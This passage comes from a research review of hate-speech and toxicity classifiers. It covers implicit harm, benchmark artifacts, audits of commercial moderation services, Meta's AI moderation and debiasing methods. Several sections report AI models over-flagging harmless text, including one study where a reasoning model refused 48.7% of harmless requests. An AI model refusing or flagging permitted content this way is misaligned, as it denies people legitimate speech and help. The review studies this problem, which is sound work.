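| HateSonar | 48.6% | 39.9% | 54.6% |
| Perspective API | 61.3% | 50.1% | 63.7% |
| Classifier that counts words | 67.7% | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| BERT | 66.0% | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| BERT with extra training text | 73.2% | 67.8% | 77.5% |

These figures imply that about 36% of the test texts were implicit hate. A program that flagged nothing would therefore have been right about 64% of the time, as often as Perspective. HateSonar's result is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers had already removed the tweets it found offensive.

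The word-counting classifier caught slightly more implicit hate than plain BERT did, but with more false alarms. The tweets contained almost no slurs or swear words, so other words in them must predict the label. A classifier can therefore still improve its score on a benchmark of implicit harm by learning lexical artifacts.

For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 hostile or neutral example sentences about one of 13 minority groups and had it write similar ones. The resulting dataset has 274,186 statements, 98.2% of which contain no profanity or slurs. Each group appears in about as many "toxic" statements as "benign" ones, so a classifier can't succeed by treating a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Both commercial services and academic classifiers misclassified some of the statements.

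ToxiGen's labels come from the prompts used to generate the statements, however, and readers often disagree with the labels. In one check, annotators agreed with the label for 95.2% of the statements from neutral prompts but only 67.7% of those from hostile prompts. Agreement was 40.3% for "toxic" statements in a small part of the dataset where the researchers had steered GPT-3 towards sentences that HateBERT would misjudge. A classifier that marks a "toxic" ToxiGen statement as harmless may therefore be right. The 792 statements that people rated individually are a better test, and HateBERT and a RoBERTa classifier each had an AUC of 0.57 on them.

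### Explicit and implicit harm in the same language model

Large language models' results depend heavily on the prompt. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) tested four models on Latent Hatred. Claude 3 Haiku scored 15.83 with instructions alone and 72.20 with a few labelled examples, while GPT-3.5 rose only from 72.02 to 75.30. A few examples can't teach a model much about stereotypes, so Haiku's low first score probably reflects how it processed the instructions rather than a lack of information about stereotypes. Language models can also flag too much. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Go To Extremes*, found them excessively sensitive when asked to detect implicit hate.

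*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), the most recent direct comparison of explicit and implicit harm, uses 2,000 jokes in English and 1,000 in Arabic. Seven volunteers labelled each joke as safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful. The table shows the share of harmful jokes that each model missed. The share of safe jokes flagged can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

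| Model | English explicit missed | English implicit missed | English safe flagged | Arabic explicit missed | Arabic implicit missed | Arabic safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 8% | 14.4% | 28.1% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 21.3% | 5% | 34.4% | 52.9% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 34.7% | 1% | 30.6% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 23.6% | 4% | 22.2% | 37.6% | 6% |
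| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 16.7% | 24.9% | 5% | 38.3% | 56.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.3% | 17.2% | 19% | 22.8% | 44.9% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 69.5% | 2% | 43.3% | 58.4% | 23% |

In English, GPT-5.2 missed only slightly more implicit harm than explicit harm, and the Gemini models missed less. The smaller open models had clear gaps between the two. In Arabic, every model in the table missed at least 13 percentage points more implicit harm than explicit harm. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

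Gemini 3 Pro missed more harmful jokes than its predecessor, but it flagged almost no safe ones. It seems to have applied a narrower definition of harm rather than failed to understand the jokes. The annotators' guideline was broad and counted a joke as harmful if it had a sexual, violent or religious theme that could cause discomfort. Many moderators would allow one of the "explicitly harmful" examples, a pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard.

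Because the guideline required safe jokes to be free of all these themes, a model could do well by reacting to the topic. GPT-5.2's low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that it understands what makes the jokes harmful, though it is still useful to anyone who wants such jokes flagged. On English memes, where the point often depends on combining a picture with its caption, GPT-5.2 missed 11.5% of the explicit harm and 50.3% of the implicit harm.

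### Metaphorical hate speech

Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on 150 explicit, 150 implicit and 150 metaphorical statements of hate. The metaphorical ones were machine-written versions of openly hateful statements. In one, a call for an all-white country became advice on growing white roses. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, as well as specialised systems such as ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service.

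Each model had to judge whether a text broke a stated rule. Every model caught more than 71% of the explicit statements, but the best result on the metaphorical ones, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, was only 54.6%.

The test has two gaps, so this weakness may be less serious than it looks. It contained no harmless metaphors, so a model could have scored 100% by flagging everything. And the three annotators who approved each metaphor compared it with the hateful original. In one example, the writer hopes that desert winds will blow "them" gently home. A reader who knows that the original says a group should stay in the Middle East can see the hostility. Without the original, the sentence could be read as a blessing, and a classifier that flagged it would probably also flag a lot of poetry.

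In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues placed an explicitly hateful statement in a conversation and counted how often the chatbot refused to continue or gave a warning.

| Model | Explicit statement alone | After one neutral line | After a neutral line and three metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 89% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96% | 92% | 77% |
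| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 68% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 75% | 40% |

Missing cue words can't explain this fall, because the explicit statement was present every time. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to the metaphors rather than the length of the conversation, but each added metaphor also made the conversation longer. Three neutral lines before the explicit statement would have been the right control. Llama's fall from 90% to 68% after a single neutral line suggests that length or position matters, at least for that model. Nobody had asked the chatbots to classify anything, so some may also have recognised the hate and continued the conversation anyway.

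Two studies of metaphor, neither about hate speech, support the idea that language models rely on surface features. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' performance depended more on shared vocabulary and sentence length than on whether a text was metaphorical. *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding* (2025) found that models make limited use of context when analysing metaphors.

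### What the misses can be traced to

A high miss rate on implicit harm is often taken as proof of a shortcut, but a miss can also come from missing knowledge or context, or from the threshold. Implicit hate itself varies in what a reader needs to judge it, which may be only the surface of the text, the identity of a hidden target or some missing context, as Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*

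The evidence that classifiers use familiar insults as a shortcut is indirect. In Han and Tsvetkov's experiment, new labels raised recall on veiled posts from 1.2% to 76.0%, which shows that the classifier could learn to detect most of those posts. But because the researchers changed the labels and left the cue words in place, the experiment can't show whether the classifier had relied on familiar insults or had learned from its original labels that veiled posts were harmless. Masking the cue words while keeping the labels correct would separate the two explanations.

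Some misses occur because the threshold is too high. Nario and colleagues also tested their ordinary toxicity classifier on social media posts with low Perspective scores, some of which contained subtle attacks on a group. It caught 4% of these attacks at a threshold of 0.5 and 29% at 0.3. Its AUC was 0.67, so it could partly tell the attacks from other posts, but most of that ability was lost at the higher threshold. On the covertly toxic news comments, the AUC was 0.52, which is close to chance, so no threshold would have helped.

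The best evidence that missing knowledge plays a part is the difference between English and Arabic jokes. GPT-4o and the Gemini models had a gap only in Arabic, even though implicit jokes lack overt toxicity in both languages. If the lack of cue words were the whole problem, the models should have had a gap in English too. A plausible reason for the difference is that they know too little about Arab societies and dialects. It could also be that many of the English jokes came from public collections the models may have seen in training, or that the English jokes rely more on puns.

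ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 implicitly hateful posts that their best BERT classifier had missed, to find out why it missed them. Some posts had more than one feature that could explain the error.

| Feature of the missed post | Share |
|---|---|
| How it frames a person or group, as in a headline about convicted Muslims | 25% |
| An implied link between clauses, as in "I like him and he's white" | 19% |
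| Idiom or colloquial language | 17% |
| Coded symbols, such as #WPWW for "white pride world wide" | 15% |
| Irony | 15% |
| Assumptions about social norms | 11% |
| Metaphor | 7% |

The list is a good guide to what implicit hate looks like, but it doesn't establish why the classifier failed. ElSherief and colleagues give no figures for the posts it caught, and if 15% of those also contained coded symbols, the symbols would not explain the misses. The researchers also tried to supply missing knowledge by adding information from two databases about the people, groups and concepts in each post. Recall fell slightly, from 73.2% to 72.3% with one database and 70.0% with the other. This is only weak evidence against missing facts as the main cause, because the system averaged the facts into a list of numbers, which is very different from telling a reader what "WPWW" stands for, and one of the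 databases had a match for only about half of the posts.

### Harm that annotators dispute

Sometimes it is unclear whether a classifier has missed harm, because people disagree about whether the text is harmful. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) argues that people are bound to disagree about whether indirect expressions, such as comments that treat migration as a disease, are hate speech. It recommends asking annotators as little as possible for their own opinion of what counts as hate.

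For Latent Hatred, three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or harmless. All three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, and two of the three agreed on a further 49.7%. The average crowdworker therefore matched the majority label about 83% of the time, which is a generous figure because each worker's own vote counted towards the majority. BERT's accuracy was 78.3% on the slightly easier task of separating implicit hate from harmless text. BERT matched the labels not much less often than an individual annotator did, and some of its errors are probably on tweets where one of the three annotators would have agreed with it.

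All three annotators agreed on 55.2% of the rated ToxiGen statements. Disagreement matters even more in Nario and colleagues' dataset, because they selected comments that most of the original raters had not considered toxic. A low AUC on such comments may result as much from unstable labels as from a weak classifier.

Some disagreement among raters comes from unclear instructions rather than different values. In an early version of Nario and colleagues' task, 43% of raters failed to mark "Peter is an idiot" as overtly offensive. The researchers then added two questions that prompted raters to think about toxic words and about who might feel targeted, and the failure rate fell to 5%. Raters still missed many stereotypes and veiled threats until the instructions included a table of examples. Better instructions probably can't settle the dispute over whether a complaint about immigration is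 hateful, though.

### Regularities in implicit-harm data

To collect abusive text without slurs, researchers have to search for some other feature, and a classifier can learn that feature instead of the abuse. In 2022, Wiegand and colleagues built a dataset of implicit abuse by looking for tweets in which a group is the subject of a negative verb, such as "Gay people are contaminating our planet". Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, trained three simple classifiers on this dataset and tested them on implicitly abusive tweets with more varied grammar. The table shows the F1 scores.

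| Classifier | Same dataset | Varied tweets | Varied tweets, hate against the same groups | Varied tweets, after training on some of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

F1 fell by 15 to 21 points on the varied tweets. The original dataset covers only gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, but limiting the hateful test tweets to those groups recovered less than half the loss. Parent and colleagues conclude that the sentence pattern had biased the classifiers.

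That is likely, but the experiment changed more than the grammar. In the training data, the classifiers had to separate abuse of a group from harmless statements. In the varied set, nearly all the negative examples were also abusive but didn't target an identity group, so the task was different and harder. Replacing them with harmless tweets improved one classifier slightly and made the other two worse, so the abusive negatives don't explain the drop. Training on some of the varied tweets would improve results regardless of what the difference was. A cleaner test would change the structure of the original sentences but keep their meaning. Parent and colleagues also left out large language models, whose training data might have included the test tweets, so the drop may not be the same size for those models.

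Latent Hatred has a similar problem. Three of its six categories of implicit hate were so small that ElSherief and colleagues enlarged them, adding texts from other datasets and tweets that a BERT classifier had picked out. Readers can calculate the second column from the category sizes before and after they were enlarged.

| Category | Added later | Missed by the best BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
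| Incitement | 7% | 36.3% |
| White grievance | 5% | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | 72% | 12.3% |
| Irony | 83% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | 91% | 5.5% |

The classifier missed far less in the three enlarged categories, probably because BERT does well on tweets that BERT selected and because texts from other websites are easy to recognise by their style. ElSherief and colleagues warned of both risks when they described the additions. The last column therefore probably doesn't show that irony is easy to detect and incitement hard.

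Near-duplicate sentences can also make accuracy figures unreliable. *ImpScore* (2024), which measures how implicit a sentence is, found that one band of highly implicit sentences in an adversarial hate speech dataset consisted largely of copies that differed in a single word, such as "clearly" or "surely". A model that classifies one copy correctly will probably classify the others correctly, so its accuracy in that band depends on very few independent examples.

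These regularities inflate reported gains when the training and test texts come from the same source. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two classifiers on ToxiGen and tested them on its human-rated statements and on three datasets of human-written text. The figures are AUCs before and after that training.

| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
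| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Both classifiers improved on every dataset, so they learned something general. But HateBERT's average gain on human-written text was about a third of its gain on ToxiGen, and RoBERTa's was less than a fifth. Different definitions of harm may explain part of the shortfall. On Latent Hatred, the classifiers still rated the harmless post as more hateful in about a third of all pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, although their ToxiGen results alone would suggest that they had almost solved the problem.

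## Audits of commercial services and reports from platforms

Many website operators buy their harm classifier as a service and never see its weights or training data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective.

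Of their four datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate, while Social Bias Frames and the machine-written ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate. For ToxiGen and Civil Comments, the researchers kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. This removes many disputed labels but makes the test easier than real moderation. Each table cell gives the share of harmful texts missed, followed by the share of harmless texts flagged.

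| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Frames | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% |

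Every service missed a larger share of the harm in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Each also raised the most false alarms on HateXplain, where it flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts.

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The dataset was half harmful and half harmless, so OpenAI's accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%. OpenAI has since replaced the version that the researchers tested.

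### How much of Perspective's failure was the threshold

Perspective missed 75.4% of the harmful ToxiGen statements but only 20.9% of the harmful Civil Comments. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so it scored a random harmful statement above a random harmless one about five times in six. This suggests that Perspective can recognise implicit hate to some extent, but many harmful statements that scored higher than most harmless ones still fell below the threshold.

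A rough calculation can separate the two problems. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts, suitably rescaled, form two bell curves of equal width. On ToxiGen, where the AUC was 82.9%, the best threshold would then miss 25% of the harmful statements and flag 25% of the harmless ones, lowering the average of the two error rates from 38% to 25%. On Civil Comments, where the AUC was 97.2%, the best threshold would lower the average from 12% to 9%.

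The gap between the datasets would therefore shrink from 26 percentage points to 16. On this estimate, the threshold explains more than a third of the gap, and the rest comes from Perspective ranking the ToxiGen statements less well. The bell curves are an approximation. At Perspective's actual false positive rate on ToxiGen, they predict that it would miss 82% of the harmful statements, but it actually missed 75.4%.

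Perspective already flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and lowering the threshold enough to catch polite-sounding stereotypes would flag even more of them.

The Civil Comments result may also overstate Perspective's performance. Jigsaw published that dataset, and the AUC matches the 0.97 to 0.99 that it reports for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues found much lower AUCs on the other three datasets, and they warn that overlap between training and test data can inflate such results.

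### Swapping the group in a sentence

Hartmann and colleagues tested the effect of identity terms directly by comparing the scores of sentences that differed only in one word, using 34 word pairs such as "gay" and "straight". They compared 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of whether a post is hateful, although swapping the group can sometimes change what a real post means.

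Words for most minority groups raised the score more than words for the corresponding majority did, usually by a larger margin in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. Words for Latino people were an exception to the overall pattern and often scored lower than words for white people.

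The choice of comparison word matters a lot here. The table gives average scores across the five services for some of the template sentences, all of them harmless.

| Sentence | Score | Comparison sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 |
| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | Being White is fun | 0.33 |
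| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 |
| Being Female is fun | 0.16 | Being Male is fun | 0.18 |

By this measure, the services have a slight bias in favour of Black people. But "Being White is fun" scores almost twice as high as "Being Male is fun", so the services may be reacting to any mention of race. A classifier that gave higher scores to sentences containing "Black" or "White", by the same amount for each, would show no bias in this test but would still flag harmless conversations about race. Adding a version of each sentence that names no group would reveal this problem.

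HateXplain shows how such a reaction could arise. Of the posts the researchers took from it for the swaps, 85% were labeled hateful, as were 97% of those containing words such as "Muslim" or "Islam". A classifier trained on similar data could learn to treat those words as evidence of hate. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their training data were similar.

### The words behind the wrong verdicts

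For the ToxiGen and HateXplain texts that each service misjudged, Hartmann and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which divide a text's score among its words. When OpenAI's service flagged harmless ToxiGen statements, the words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false alarms, 26 were identity terms. When the services missed harmful statements, positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" often lowered the score.

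These lists are suggestive, but they also contain "steel", "waiting" and "penguin", so some of the averages may depend on very few texts. The researchers analysed only the errors, so the lists can't show how often the same words contributed to correct verdicts. A service that stopped reacting to "kill" would raise fewer false alarms but might miss more threats.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and classified the reasons. The table shows the lowest and highest share among the five services for some categories.

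| Type of error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: neutral mention of a group | 6% (Perspective) | 27% (Microsoft) |
| False alarm: description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 9% (Microsoft) | 35% (Google) |
| False alarm: slur used without hate | 5% (Google) | 23% (Perspective) |
| False alarm: reply that opposes hate | 6% (OpenAI) | 9% (three services) |
| Miss: implicit hate | 19% (OpenAI) | 28% (Microsoft) |
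| Miss: unfamiliar name for the target | 8% (Google, Perspective) | 15% (Amazon) |
| Miss: positive words in a hateful text | 4% (Amazon) | 9% (Google) |

The paper concludes that the services rely heavily on identity terms. The word swaps show that these terms raise scores, but the researchers attributed at most 27% of any service's false alarms to a neutral mention of a group, and an even smaller share of the misses to positive words. The readers looked at the Shapley values while classifying the errors, so their counts don't independently check the word lists. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was about 0.6), and they judged 13% of Perspective's "false alarms" to be hateful.

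The audit is good evidence of which words change a score, but much weaker evidence of how the services came to react to them. Keyword searches, careless annotators or deliberate caution could all produce the same scores. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews, half of which were harmless, and the researchers could not tell whether Google had made it this cautious on purpose, for use with human reviewers.

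### When one classifier labels, filters and grades

Errors in a widely used classifier affect research as well as its customers. In their 2026 survey, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, and 83 tested it alongside other detectors. The other 140 relied on it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training text.

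One way errors spread is through labelling. Researchers have used Perspective's scores as training labels, and a model trained on those labels learns Perspective's mistakes too. Han and Tsvetkov's copy of Perspective missed nearly all veiled posts, but it would have looked almost perfect if graded by its agreement with Perspective.

Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove flagged text from language models' training data. The survey cites a 2021 paper by Welbl and colleagues as an example. It also cites a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, which found that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. The C4 word list, also documented in 2021, was a cruder filter with a similar weakness.

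Sap and colleagues' classifier indicates the possible scale, although it learned from tweets and is not Perspective. It wrongly flagged almost half of the harmless tweets in African American English, but only about 9% of the harmless tweets in white-aligned English. If 5% of the harmless text in a collection were in African American English, a filter with these error rates would reduce that share to about 3%. The subtle hostility that the filter missed would remain.

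The same classifier may then be used to evaluate the finished language model. At the rates above, it would label the model's harmless text in African American English toxic almost half the time. A model that couldn't write the dialect because the filter had removed too much of it from the training data would therefore score as safer.

The survey shows that researchers used Perspective at all three stages, but it does not measure how much worse this made any language model. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the filter and have people, not Perspective, judge the results.

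*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective affected published results. It reports that in RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set for language models, a later version changed the rating of about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, reducing the number rated toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken the effect of the update for progress on safety.

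Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A researcher who submitted a long comment or web page in one piece got a score for only its opening.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw is not offering help with moving to another service.

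To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to check old results and compare new classifiers with Perspective. But they won't be able to change a word in a text and see how the score changes, which is the most direct way to find out what affected Perspective's scores. That would require the model itself, and the survey includes a request for Jigsaw to release its versions of the model and the instructions it gave annotators.

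The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so switching to it would keep the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, and OpenAI can also change the model behind it without changing its name. Guard models with public weights stay the same, but their results depend on the policy that each user writes into the prompt, and researchers often don't record which version of the policy they used.

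### Meta's language models and its staff

The largest platforms build their own systems, so outsiders can't send them test sentences as they can with a commercial service. Evidence about these systems comes mainly from the companies and their employees.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. According to Meta, early versions caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

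By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. One insider complained that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that there was too little oversight.

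*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises further criticism from employees, which the Guardian published on 25 November. The employees said that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee called the situation "really a mess".

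Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that users could appeal. The Decoder had already given both figures in its summary of the June report, so they may not describe the system in November.

Both sides could be right, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose human reviewers make 800 mistakes on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages, while the AI makes 600 and 270 on the same posts. The AI then makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more on posts in other languages. Employees who handle complaints in those languages would see the system get much worse.

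Meta's statement also omits how often human reviewers make mistakes, so 13% fewer could mean one fewer error in a hundred decisions or one in ten thousand. Meta doesn't explain who decided what counted as a mistake, either. The employees gave no error rates, and after watching colleagues lose their jobs, they may notice the AI's failures more than its successes. Their accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes occur and have become harder to correct, but not that mistakes have become more frequent.

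Neither side's evidence identifies the cause. A post removed for lack of "nuance" might contain a word that the model associates with harm, or it might use slang that wasn't in the model's training data. Meta might also have set the threshold for removal too low. Employees with access to the system could test these explanations, but the published accounts describe only the results.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta's moderation models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If reviewers misread a dialect, the models would learn that error, much as classifiers learned from annotators' errors in Sap and colleagues' study. Appeals also mostly concern posts that someone disputed, so the models may have seen few of the subtle harmful posts that nobody reported or removed.

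### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, may be able to learn more. In March, its co-chairs responded to Meta's plans in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), saying the plans could lead to fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. On 1 October, the Board invited public comments on how companies should use language models in moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the models' known difficulties. The Board asks how the models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in languages with little training data, and how outsiders should test them.

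One reply, from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit organisation that monitors antisemitism online, describes an AI-made Instagram video in which Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz beside the words "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model given only the caption would find no slur or threat. To interpret the emoji, a model would have to recognise the code or work it out from the picture. The example shows what moderation requires, but a single post is not enough to estimate how often Meta's models fail.

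The Board says it has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will use that access for its report. If it can obtain error rates for each language and type of violation, it could check whether Meta's average hides the problems that employees describe. Finding the cause would require even more access, because someone would have to edit and resubmit posts and examine the decisions Meta used to train the models.

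## Attempts to reduce the dependence on single words

If a classifier flags a harmless text because of one word, weakening its response to that word should remove the false alarm. Trying to fix such a shortcut therefore also tests whether it caused the errors. But a classifier that became more lenient about everything would also raise fewer false alarms, so researchers have to measure how much harmful text it misses as well. *Safety Reconstructed* tested 13 guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. Google's ShieldGemma 27B did best and correctly left 98% of them unflagged. Its average F1 on six benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless text was 35.7, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard, presumably because it rarely flags anything.

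### Adding harmless examples

The most direct way to weaken a link between a word and a label is to add examples that contradict it. According to Ramponi and Tonelli, Dixon and colleagues tried this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) by adding non-toxic examples to better balance the data.

Balancing a dataset by adding harmless comments can take a lot of examples. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, by Adragna, Creager and colleagues, reports that about 28% of the comments about Black people in the Civil Comments dataset are toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. To bring that share down to 11%, a developer would have to add about 1,550 harmless comments per 1,000 existing comments about Black people, of which 720 are already harmless. If the added comments all came from one source, the classifier could learn to recognise the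 source. Schwartz and Stanovsky also pointed out that balancing single words still leaves misleading combinations of words.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and found that it also refused 48.7% of harmless ones. They identified the words that most influenced its refusals and added harmless requests containing those words to the training data. False refusals fell to 28.0%, but the share of harmful requests the model resisted also fell, from 90.2% to 85.9%.

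When they built the harmless requests around randomly chosen words from the harmful prompts instead, false refusals still fell to 35.3%. Almost two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the influential words, and may have come from training on more harmless requests. But the model trained with random words resisted only 80.2% of harmful requests. Choosing the influential words reduced both kinds of error more, which is decent evidence that those words had caused some of the refusals.

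### Filtering and relabelling tweets

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compared several remedies on one dataset of about 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 were toxic. One remedy was to filter out easy examples, on the assumption that a classifier can solve them with a shortcut. The researchers tracked how confidently a RoBERTa classifier gave each tweet its correct label during training, kept the hardest third and trained a new classifier on it. They also trained classifiers on the easiest third and on a random third.

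Another remedy, debiased training, pairs RoBERTa with a simple model whose only input is how often words from a list occur. The two models train together and make a joint prediction. Learning patterns the simple model already captures does little to improve that prediction, so training encourages RoBERTa to learn other patterns. After training, the researchers kept only RoBERTa.

| Training method | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Accuracy on all tweets |
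|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10.2% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Random third | 9.3% | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| Debiased, swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | 89.7% |
| Debiased, swear words, slurs and identity terms | 11.2% | 44.6% | 90.4% |

Filtering only slightly weakened the correlation between swear words and toxicity, which was 0.67 in the full dataset and still 0.58 in the hardest third. The correlation was higher in the easiest third, at 0.77, so a classifier trained on that third should have raised the most false alarms, but it raised the fewest. Part of the reason is that it also missed more toxic tweets. Its F1 on tweets with identity terms was 86.8, compared with 89.8 for the classifier trained on all tweets, and F1 can't fall along with false alarms unless misses rise.

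Wrong labels in the test set may also contribute. The researchers give three examples of doubtful labels, and the classifier trained on the easiest third predicted the doubtful label in all three. A classifier that had learned the annotators' habits would score well on such a test.

Debiased training against swear words removed about a third of the false alarms on tweets that contain them. It also reduced F1 on those tweets from 97.3 to 87.9, so the classifier missed many more of the toxic ones. False alarms on identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. The classifier may have replaced one shortcut with another, although the results varied by more than a point between training runs.

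For dialect, the researchers changed the labels instead. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6.

They conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. Their results support this only weakly, because training on the hardest third of the data reduced the false positive rate to 13.7% and raised F1 slightly, to 92.6. However, F1 may understate how well relabelling works, because if annotators also misread the dialect in the test tweets, a classifier loses points whenever it corrects them. Translation can also make a real insult more polite, in which case the new label would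 be wrong.

### Masking identity terms

Ramponi and Tonelli edited the training text. In one version, they deleted the identity terms on their list of spurious artifacts. In another, they masked the terms, replacing each with the same special token. They did the same with the other spurious tokens on the list, such as "people" and "country". After deletion, the classifier links hate to the neighbouring words instead, while masking makes it link hate to the special token, which never appears in real posts.

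The table shows the results for BERT trained on Twitter data and tested on Stormfront data. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain identity terms. F1 is the average of the scores for hateful and harmless posts.

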